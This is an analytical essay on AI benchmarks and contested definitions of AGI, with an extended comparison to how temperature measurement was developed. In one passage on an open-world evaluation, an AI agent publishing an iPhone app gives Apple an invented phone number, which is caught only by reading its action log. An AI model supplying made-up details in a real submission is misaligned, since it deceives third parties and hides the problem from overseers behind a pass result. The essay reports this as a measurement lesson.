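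The rise in FrontierMath scores was still a good early sign of the mathematical results that followed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model had already helped to solve long-standing problems by the time of its release, and the large wave of new theorems came within weeks. The theorems show that much of the ability was real, which was reasonable to doubt in August, when the high scores might have reflected practice on similar questions. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, these external results are evidence that the benchmark measured something like research ability in mathematics, even though its makers wrote it for AI.

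Researchers can also give the same benchmark to several models, which they can't do fairly with an open problem once it has been solved. If one model proves the Riemann hypothesis, next year's models will probably have been trained on the proof, and the result doesn't show whether a competitor's model could have done the same. A list of famous problems can also run out. At a rate of 32 every six months, models would solve the top 100 in less than two years.

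### One long task in the real world

Kapoor and colleagues propose *open-world evaluations*, in which researchers closely study how an AI agent handles one or a few tasks in realistic conditions. These tasks might take a person days or weeks. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA.

They argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. A task precise enough for automatic marking is also precise enough to train on, so scores can overstate what a system will do elsewhere. But a benchmark with hundreds of tasks leaves little money for each one, so scores can also understate what a system could achieve with a large budget. For example, Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and that is too expensive to repeat several hundred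 times to get an average.

For their own first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and see the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was for writing the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review.

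Apple's review is a good external criterion because it existed before AI agents could write apps, and Apple has no stake in any theory of intelligence. But it is a low bar, since approval means only that an app is acceptable for sale. It also misses some problems. The agent gave Apple an invented phone number, which Kapoor and colleagues discovered by reading the record of the agent's actions and would not have learned from a "pass" score alone.

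Kapoor and colleagues admit that one success can't show how often an agent would succeed. Even an agent that completes the whole process only 20% of the time could succeed in a single trial. Such trials also can't rank models reliably, and they are hard to repeat because next year's agent may find this year's solution on the internet. They work best as early warnings. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, since many more agents may soon be submitting apps.

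### Who chooses the outcomes

Researchers can choose an outcome with AI in mind even when the outcome itself is entirely independent of AI. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for selecting fields by their share of the economy. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that a test of the best models should cover the fields where those models will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, therefore includes chip design, quantitative trading and AI research itself, and leaves out government and property.

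Choosing fields by where AI promises to be useful is reasonable for an investor who wants to know what the next model will be worth. But it makes a measure of general ability circular again, because AI's weakness in fields left out, such as the work of a town council, will never lower the score.

AI benchmarks barely cover most occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examines 29 benchmarks and finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations have even one task with five or more test questions. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of 89 in healthcare. These gaps are large, though Mercor has an interest in pointing them out because it makes such benchmarks.

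Mathematics has a similar difficulty. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI's October results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems. The list is ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which language models ranked by comparing problems in pairs, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models given the most weight. ProofAtlas says the ranking is not a consensus of experts. The problems and proofs are real, but the claim that the proofs are important rests partly on rankings by OpenAI's own models. Counting how often papers mention a problem, as djbinder did, is cruder but avoids this circularity.

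Two external counts of what seems to be the same thing can also disagree. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at software security flaws, which AI has become good at finding. Databases of known flaws have been growing much faster than databases of flaws that attackers have used. Both are public records that nobody designed to measure AI, but people will still cite whichever one supports their view of how rapid progress is.

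### Theorems and office work

By late 2026, how much progress AI appeared to have made depended greatly on the outcome chosen. On famous open problems, AI systems were doing in months what had taken mathematicians decades, but judged by Epoch AI's tasks, no model was ready to replace a member of staff.

Some of this contrast comes from how people count successes and failures. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, roughly 9%. That record would be extraordinary for a mathematician, but an office worker who completed 9% of assignments would soon lose the job. In research the best results matter and failures do little harm, whereas in an office somebody has to find and repair each failure.

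The models also differed, since the Riemann proof came from Anthropic's internal models and Epoch AI tested publicly available ones. But GPT-6 Astra allows a comparison within one model. It came close to full marks on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but could not reliably meet Epoch AI's standard in the first round. Its benchmark results were also uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a record 170 on a mathematical version of Epoch AI's index but 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

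*Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It separates technical difficulty, which remains when a worker has all the information and authority the task requires, from organisational difficulty, which comes from having to obtain them. In the paper's example, an employee must work out some colleagues' official start dates after two companies merge. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are scattered among a handbook, a merger agreement, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources conflict, and some are confidential.

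An open problem in mathematics, by contrast, is extremely hard, but the whole question fits on a page and nobody needs permission to answer it. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 118 claimed to cover any organisational difficulty. Organisational difficulty explains the merger example better than it explains Epoch AI's results, where several failures, such as the cluttered chart and the botched experiment, were failures of judgment by a model that had the information it needed. AI may also have advanced faster in mathematics because a computer can check a proof, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. No comparable check exists for deciding which finding in a report deserves the headline.

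Success at proving theorems does not have to carry over to other work quickly, or at all. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but expected people who understood the ideas to find some. Failing at Epoch AI's tasks does not make the proofs less impressive. A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis but could not plan a small study or design a clear chart would be unusual, but people would still call them intelligent.

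Whether such a profile amounts to AGI depends on which outcomes the definition includes. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, with gaps that are becoming harder to describe. He notes that his definition excludes most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. A definition that included those jobs would put the same model further from AGI, however many new theorems it proved.

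## Who decides that AGI has been reached

A model that proves famous theorems but can't finish an office task is close to AGI under some definitions and far from it under others, so someone has to choose the definition. When a house is built, the client usually specifies it, a builder builds it, and a surveyor certifies that it is finished, which releases the builder's payment. A builder who could also change the plans and sign the certificate would be tempted to declare the house finished early.

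A single company can define AGI, try to build it, announce that it has succeeded and profit from the announcement. OpenAI came close to doing all four under its contract with Microsoft.

### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In July 2019, Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) uses OpenAI's announcements to trace the history of the clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

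OpenAI's charter made paid work the standard for AGI, rather than conversation or puzzles. It did not say how autonomous a system must be, which humans it must outperform, or whether "most" work means most hours, most wages or most occupations. These gaps do little harm in a mission statement, but in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft they meant that valuable rights depended on someone's judgment. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, public accounts indicate that OpenAI was at first the one to make that judgment. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration or none.

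A later agreement reportedly replaced this judgment with a number. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under terms agreed in 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This is an operational definition of the kind Bridgman proposed, and it made an early declaration much harder. But the "ability to generate" profits could include profits not yet earned. If OpenAI had earned $10 billion and expected another $90 billion from the same systems, whether it had reached AGI would have depended on how much people trusted the forecast.

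Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence. A company could make $100 billion from a narrow product that nobody else sold, while competition could keep the profits from a general system low. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the economist Basil Halperin thinks rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave them like Uber and Lyft, which make money but are less profitable than Google or Apple. A price war could therefore postpone AGI under the reported definition without making any model less capable.

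In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights would also end with AGI. The decision now mattered less, however, because Microsoft would keep some rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI.

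The panel could have stopped a premature declaration of AGI. But the announcement did not say that the panel could act without a declaration, so OpenAI might have built an AGI without declaring it, leaving the panel nothing to verify. The announcement also did not name the experts or say what criteria they would use. A joint statement in February 2026 said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but did not give the definition. If the panel had to apply the charter's wording, it would not have shared OpenAI's financial interest, but it would still have had to decide which humans and which work to count.

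Another provision of the agreement partly avoided this difficulty. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, thresholds on computing power would apply to its models. The computing power used in training is only a rough guide to a model's intelligence, but two companies can agree on how much was used.

In April 2026 Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were to continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison and The Verge concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The companies did not explain the change, so it is not evidence that they had found the clause unworkable. But the new terms replaced a disputed concept with dates and a cap, which can be applied without a theory of intelligence.

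The two companies could renegotiate because both had signed the contract. Aguilera Briones points out that governments adopting someone else's threshold for AGI have no comparable right to renegotiate it. The 19 countries in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index produce about 6.6% of the world's economic output but receive only 1.12% of global investment in AI. They mostly use definitions and benchmarks made elsewhere. Aguilera Briones recommends that such countries at least develop the expertise to challenge a definition, which is cheaper than building their own models.

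### "Welcome to the AGI era"

In late August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both used the term AGI and dismissed it. On the *Sources* podcast he called it "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). At about the same time, a Japanese news report, *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026), said he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system that could be called AGI. These statements are compatible, since a person can predict how others will use a term without thinking it is a good one. But a company that takes both positions can benefit from the term without having to say what would count as AGI.

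OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

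That reply supports Willison's conclusion about the clause. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI the previous winter, the declaration would have gone to the expert panel and could have ended Microsoft's revenue share. By September, Brockman could say much the same thing without affecting those payments, and nobody had to verify it. The end of the clause removed a financial reason for OpenAI to declare AGI, but it apparently also left the panel, the only formal check on such a declaration, without a purpose.

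In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads Brockman as making a historical claim, not reporting that Astra had passed a measurement of AGI. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without having every feature of today's phones, and Astra might similarly mark a beginning that becomes clear only later. Brockman also left open which model would qualify. He told the technology site Stratechery that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, according to 卜 in *OpenAI总裁*. A survey could check that prediction, but it would measure public opinion rather than the model.

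Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Astra was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, mentions 400,000 more on the way. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He did, although Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day. But having an incentive does not make his claim false.

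Huang's own definition of AGI gives a better reason to doubt his claim. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, and had said that AGI was already here. His September post, by Fortune's count the third time he had declared AGI, did not mention that definition. If AGI already existed in March, it did not arrive with Astra. Nor had anyone shown that Astra could create a billion-dollar company. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that the idea remains "a hypothetical" until someone builds such a business with an AI model, or an agent builds one alone.

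Brockman's claim also looks weak under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all the office work that Astra did for it. One employer's tasks are a small part of the economy, but a system that met the charter's definition should probably have completed at least one of them without needing revision.

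### Astra and the older tests

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on AGI, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so the society compared Astra's known results with tests and frameworks that researchers had already proposed.

Some of these tests are much older than language models. They include Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by creating something its designers cannot explain from its design. Nilsson's Employment Test concerns jobs that people are paid to do, and Wozniak's Coffee Test involves making coffee in an unfamiliar house. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society's table gives no results for Astra, only evidence from earlier GPT models.

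Astra's results on newer tests were uneven. It got a near-perfect score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. The percentages alone do not show how well a person would have done on the last two tests, though many people would expect a human-level system to score higher.

The society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI can build but much weaker evidence of what Astra can do. A company could own one system that proves theorems, another that drives cars and a third that runs an office, and still have no single system that does all three.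 The same distinction applies to Brockman's remark, because someone could believe that OpenAI has reached AGI without believing that Astra is an AGI.

Old tests have the advantage that nobody could have chosen them to make Astra look good or bad. But comparing Astra against them doesn't show which tests matter. Whether the coffee test is relevant, for example, depends on whether one thinks general intelligence requires a body. AGI Society acknowledges that there is no generally accepted test.

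### Already here in 2023, or still to come

Some researchers date the arrival of AGI years earlier than Brockman does. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas explains to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that he separates how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general even though they could barely produce coherent text. Predicting the next word in any text requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that learns to do it well can take on an open-ended range of requests.

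This argument identifies what was new about language models. But a model may be able to respond to any request without being able to fulfil it, and the argument sets no minimum standard of performance. Most definitions of AGI require human-level ability as well as breadth, and the models of 2023 did not meet those definitions.

People give different reasons for denying that Astra is an AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is close to Chollet's criterion and has the merit that anyone can test it. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, says that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His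 first point is an odd reason to deny that a system has reached human level, since doing what an expert can do, but faster, would satisfy many definitions.

Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney has another reason for not believing that Astra has achieved AGI. She says no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. If she is right, neither Brockman's claim nor its denial has clear support, and it is more consistent to conclude that the question has no answer until someone specifies a definition.

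### One claim and five kinds of definition

Aguilera Briones tries to show exactly how the answer to whether AGI has been reached depends on the definition of AGI. The paper sorts definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement. It then applies them to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones wrote this claim to represent a common argument and does not attribute it to any particular person.

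| Family | What it counts | Main example | Is the claim correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on a set of tasks | No single source | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | Human work that AI could replace | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Capability levels | Position in a scheme of levels | DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | No |
| Psychometric | A full profile of human abilities | *A Definition of AGI* | No |
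| Skill acquisition | Efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks | Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI | No |

A sixth position rejects the question, because it holds that people disagree about AGI mainly because they value different abilities and want different futures.

"Levels of AGI" rates performance separately from breadth to avoid a single yes or no. It has five levels of performance: emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A chess program could be superhuman but narrow, while a chatbot could be general but only emerging. Autonomy is rated on a third scale, so a system can reach a high level without setting its own goals. The paper classified the leading language models of its time as "Emerging AGI". The next level, "Competent AGI", is closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and no public system had reached it. Agüera y Arcas could accept that description and still say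 that AGI had arrived, because he requires only breadth. The scheme therefore clarifies the disagreement but cannot end it. It also describes what a suitable set of tests would be like but does not provide one.

The claim that AGI has been reached gets much of its appeal from the phrase "well-educated adult". A system can meet a performance definition by beating such an adult on a chosen list of tasks, but to meet the psychometric definition it has to match the adult across the whole range of abilities. A model that writes better essays than most graduates but remembers nothing from the day before could meet the first definition but not the second. People who make the claim often do not say which definition they are using.

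Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and the claim, did all the scoring alone, and used evidence from 2024 and 2025. The author acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would reach the same verdicts. The paper also groups the definitions by what they count, which builds in some of the disagreement between families. Aguilera Briones tried another grouping and got a similar result, but concedes that it kept the contrast between a system's output and the capacity behind it. These criticisms don't affect the point about the "well-educated adult", because readers can check it without relying on the scores.

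Newer evidence has weakened the skill-acquisition family's verdict against the claim, which was based largely on the best competition entry of 2025 scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Several models passed 90% in 2026, so that reason no longer applies, although ARC Prize still does not call any of them an AGI. The psychometric verdict is harder to update because *A Definition of AGI* has no official scores for models newer than GPT-5. New results can change the verdict within a family without showing which family to use.

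### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie coined the term *essentially contested concept* for words that seem to produce this kind of argument. Competent people will keep disputing the proper use of such a word, because applying it to something both describes and praises that thing. "Democracy" is an example. Two people can agree on how a country holds elections, treats its courts and funds its parties, and still disagree about whether it is a real democracy, because one cares more about majority rule and the other about protecting minorities.

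Agreeing on a meaning for "democracy" is harder than settling an ordinary ambiguity or a vague term, because each side thinks the other's meaning leaves out something important. If two people disagree about whether a bank is made of mud, and one means a riverbank, the argument ends when they notice. With a vague word such as "tall", people may simply agree on a height.

Aguilera Briones argues that AGI has several features of what Gallie called an essentially contested concept. It expresses approval, has many parts, changes as new cases appear, and has rival users who know that others dispute their use of it. Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared example from which the concept derives, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. Humans are the obvious candidate, but people disagree about which features of human intelligence matter, and humans are not artificial.

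Banning the word "AGI" is a useful test of how deep the disagreement is. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could probably agree that language models handle an open-ended range of requests and that they need enormous amounts of text to learn. Much of their argument about whether AGI has arrived would then disappear. They would still disagree about whether efficient learning is important enough to be required, which no benchmark can settle.

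However, the prediction that better evidence will not end the dispute may hold only for systems that meet some requirements for AGI and not others. Nobody thinks a pocket calculator is an AGI. If a future system learned as efficiently as people, had no important gaps in its abilities and could do every job more cheaply, it would qualify as AGI under all five families, and few people would still object. The concept is contested now partly because current systems meet only some of the requirements. A later system could end the dispute by meeting all of them, even if nobody ever agrees on how to weigh them.

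### Criteria fixed in advance

One remedy is to write down what will count as AGI before the system exists. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, did this with a list of ten tasks. They agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence that a system's intelligence is general. Marcus later cited the list as the standard in his reply to Huang.

Allowing two failures is sensible because a system can still pass despite one odd weakness. It also limits the effect of disputes, since judges who agree that a system has completed eight tasks don't need to agree about the other two. But some tasks need a lot of judgment. According to Roytburg, they include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. People will disagree about how good a screenplay is, and it is not clear what laughing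 would mean for a machine. Most well-educated adults can follow a comedy, but very few could write a film worthy of an Oscar, so the list mixes ordinary human ability with exceptional talent. A system could therefore pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with generality.

Forecasters also have to fix their criteria in advance, because a question such as "Will there be AGI by 2030?" can't be scored unless someone has decided what counts as a yes. A good forecasting question specifies the tests, the deadline and the person or source that will decide. Predictions can then be checked for accuracy, and it is harder to change the standard unnoticed. But Aguilera Briones notes that forecasting favours definitions tied to measurable trends, whether or not they would make good public standards.

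The wording can also change the forecast enormously. In expert surveys that the paper cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. For the full automation of labour, the date by which experts gave even odds was 2116. The two descriptions sound almost the same. Some experts may have expected employers to adopt the technology slowly, but a gap of 69 years suggests that many of them answered differently because the question sounded different. (The paper's evidence also predates the advances of 2026.)

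Halperin argues that if investors expect AGI, this should show up more clearly in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, than in share prices. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors believed the AI executives who talk of 10% annual growth, real rates should be near 10%, and they are not. This is useful evidence about expected growth from people who lose money if they are wrong. But it can't show whether a machine is generally intelligent, because an AGI might spread slowly through the economy and investors might misjudge it.

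Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, has proposed a more demanding test, as The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The training data would not contain the theory, so a clear success would be very hard to explain as memorisation. Physicists could recognise a correct answer, and nobody could change it afterwards to suit the system.

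The test would be hard to carry out. Modern editions of old papers often have later notes, which could give the system the answer. The examiners know the theory and might steer the system towards it with their questions. If the system failed, the cause might be a shortage of text rather than a weakness in how it learns, because there is far less text from before 1911 than today's models learn from. The test would also provide little direct evidence about a model like Astra, which has already read about relativity.

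Above all, Einstein's achievement is far beyond what people normally mean by human-level intelligence, and nearly everyone alive in 1911 would have failed this test. A system that passed would have shown extraordinary scientific creativity but might still be unable to do an ordinary task such as arranging a meeting. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so by his own definition the test could cover only part of the goal.

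### Judges with no stake

The other remedy is to take the decision away from people who gain from it. Aguilera Briones suggests asking five questions about any definition of AGI: who wrote it, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules. The answers show how far others can rely on the definition, though not whether it is true. People have similar reason to be wary of a safety standard written by the company it regulates.

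Completely disinterested experts may be hard to find. People who know enough to judge an AI system often work for AI companies, compete with them or have built a reputation on praising or criticising them. Marcus does not sell chips, but he has publicly doubted AI companies' claims for years. Judges who are not fully neutral can still disclose their interests, publish their reasons and, for tasks such as writing or design, mark the work without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it.

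An independent panel still needs a definition of AGI. Suppose a panel has five honest members, each of whom prefers a different one of the five families of definitions. They vote on the claim about the well-educated adult, based on the evidence that Aguilera Briones used. One votes yes, three vote no and one is undecided. If two people who prefer performance definitions then replace two of those who voted no, the panel votes yes by three to one, with one undecided. The verdict has changed even though no system has improved and every member has voted honestly. Whoever appoints the panel can therefore choose the verdict by choosing its members, unless the panel must apply a definition published before its members were appointed.

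## Refining goal and measure together, or dropping AGI as a goal

An honest panel of judges still needs a definition of AGI, and anyone writing a definition still needs evidence about which abilities matter. One response is to accept this circularity and alternate between improving the goal and improving its measures. Physicists did this with temperature, and their success is the main reason to think it might work for AI. Another response is to drop AGI as a goal, which removes the need to measure progress towards it.

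### From warm hands to thermometers

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang describes how scientists learned to measure temperature before they had a reliable theory of it. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, which can mislead. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

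A thermoscope contains a fluid that visibly expands as it gets hotter. It has no numbers, so it can show only which of two things is hotter. In the lukewarm water it gives a single reading, which suggests that the hands are at fault. But people first trusted thermoscopes because the fluid usually rose when they felt warmer. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on Chang's book, quotes his answer to this puzzle, the "principle of respect". A new standard has to agree with the old one enough to count as measuring the same thing, but it may overrule the old one in particular cases. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, mentions the example of caves, which feel warmer in winter than in summer, although a thermoscope shows the reverse.

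To put numbers on a thermoscope, scientists needed fixed points, things that are always at the same temperature. Early candidates included melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water that a still hand could bear. Nobody could check these with a thermometer, because thermometers depended on them. But scientists could use a thermoscope to rule out a bad candidate, if the liquid stood at a different height each time.

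Even boiling water did not give a steady temperature. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, recounts that the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. The purified water reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Scientists got steadier results by putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. About a century later, John Aitken found that steam keeps a steady temperature only because ordinary air contains dust. Without dust, steam can cool below its usual condensing point and remain steam.

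### Choosing between mercury, alcohol and air

Two fixed points leave open everything between them. A thermometer maker could mark 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam, then divide the distance into equal parts. This works only if the liquid expands evenly with temperature, and different liquids gave different answers:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
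| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The coordination problem arises again in choosing a liquid for a thermometer. To find out which liquid expands evenly, a scientist would have to compare each liquid's volume with the true temperature, which only a trustworthy thermometer could measure.

De Luc tried to avoid the circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature should be. For a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, mercury showed 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury as the closest. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton thought the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy thought they were colder. Each relied on a theory of heat that scientists later abandoned.

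In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers with almost no theory of heat. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, rather than asking which type was correct. If temperature is a real quantity, a thing has only one temperature at a time, so two instruments that disagree cannot both be right.

Mercury thermometers made of different glass disagreed with each other. According to the NYU notes, when an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Regnault then compared air thermometers filled to different densities, and their readings stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

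Regnault's method could have failed to single out one type of thermometer, since several types might have passed the test while disagreeing with one another, or none might have passed. The method was also partly circular, because he used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in his apparatus's thin connecting tubes, though the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly mattered. He established that air thermometers were consistent, but he did not show that they were right.

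### A scale that belongs to no substance

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on air or any other substance. He based it on an ideal heat engine, which takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. In his definition of 1854, the two temperatures have the same ratio as the two amounts of heat:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

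If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, the temperatures might be 400 and 300 kelvin, or about 127°C and 27°C.

This was Thomson's second definition. His first, from 1848, relied on a theory in which engines use up no heat, and he revised it after James Joule convinced him that heat turns into work. The new scale also fitted existing thermometers much better. When an air thermometer read 200°C, the first scale gave about 180, while the second stayed within half a degree of air thermometers up to 300°C.

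Nobody can build an ideal engine, since it would have no friction. Joule and Thomson instead forced gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would keep its temperature, so the slight cooling of a real gas shows how far a thermometer filled with it departs from the absolute scale. But the formula for the correction contains the absolute temperature, which is what the corrected thermometer is meant to give. Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier therefore put the uncorrected reading of an air thermometer into the formula. They could then use the result to correct the thermometer, and repeat the process with the corrected reading.

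A calculation with the formula in the NYU notes shows why this works. At the melting point of ice and normal pressure, the correction is about 0.12% of the absolute temperature, and it is inversely proportional to the cube of the temperature. If the temperature put into the formula is 1% too high, the correction comes out about 3% too small. One round therefore reduces a 1% error to 3% of 0.12%, which is less than 0.004%. The circular method would have been useless if errors had grown with each round, so scientists had to check for each gas that the corrections got smaller.

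### Starting from an imperfect standard

Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. Researchers start with an imperfect standard and use what they learn from applying it to correct it. As Granados Mateo explains, each standard is justified afterwards, by the corrections it makes possible. No stage proves that the previous one was right.

Tal summarises how the philosopher Bas van Fraassen views the process from two positions. From above, a modern physicist can use the theory of gases to explain why air worked better than mercury in thermometers. From within, Regnault had no such theory but could still see that his air thermometers agreed more closely with one another. In both views, theory and instruments came to fit together better. The process seems unjustified only to someone who insists on starting without assumptions.

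Nobody has a finished theory of general intelligence, so AI researchers do not yet have a view from above. Like Regnault, they need tests that make sense without such a theory.

Chang and van Fraassen conclude that measurement does not progress by getting closer to the truth, because the only way to compare a reading with the world is to take another reading. Isaac accepts their history but rejects this conclusion, arguing that successful measurement reveals stable features of the world that survive changes of theory. Isaac calls these features "fixed points", using the term more broadly than the thermometer makers did. The evidence for them is that different methods converge on the same number with increasing precision.

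Isaac's main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan used oil drops to measure the charge of one electron, then divided the known charge of a mole of electrons by that value. The jittering Perrin relied on was noise in Millikan's experiment, yet their results were similar. By 2014, physicists had measured the constant to at least nine significant figures.

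Categories are easier to adjust than numbers. Astronomers can keep their definition of a planet consistent by deciding that Pluto is not one, but nobody can decide that 354.0 and 360.5 are the same reading. AGI is a category, so people can always redefine it to suit the latest model. If several independent methods converged on the same number for some ability, that would be much better evidence that the ability is real.

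### Whether AI tests can improve in the same way

Regnault could reject mercury because nothing guaranteed that two mercury thermometers would agree. The closest AI equivalent to his comparison is to give one model the same test twice and change something that shouldn't matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games with different harnesses, a much larger gap than the one between Regnault's mercury readings. But people dispute whether a harness is like the glass of a thermometer, which should make no difference, or like the air pressure on boiling water, which changes the thing being measured.

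In a clearer experiment, two teams, working separately, would each write a test from the same description of an ability. If models that did well on one test did badly on the other, the description would be too loose to support a measurement. The teams would also have to use different formats, since a shared format can by itself make the results agree.

Neither test would have to be excellent by itself. Wedgwood's critics measured the heat of a kiln in several rival ways, and Chang thinks each was as poorly established as Wedgwood's shrinking clay. According to the NYU notes, the main strength of these rival methods was that they agreed with each other.

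Thermometry also kept most of what earlier standards had shown. The best thermometers still read higher near a fire than in snow, which agrees with touch. Tal notes that the designers of the atomic time scale likewise took great care to make it compatible with earlier astronomical scales. Epoch AI's index does something comparable by placing old and new AI benchmarks on one scale.

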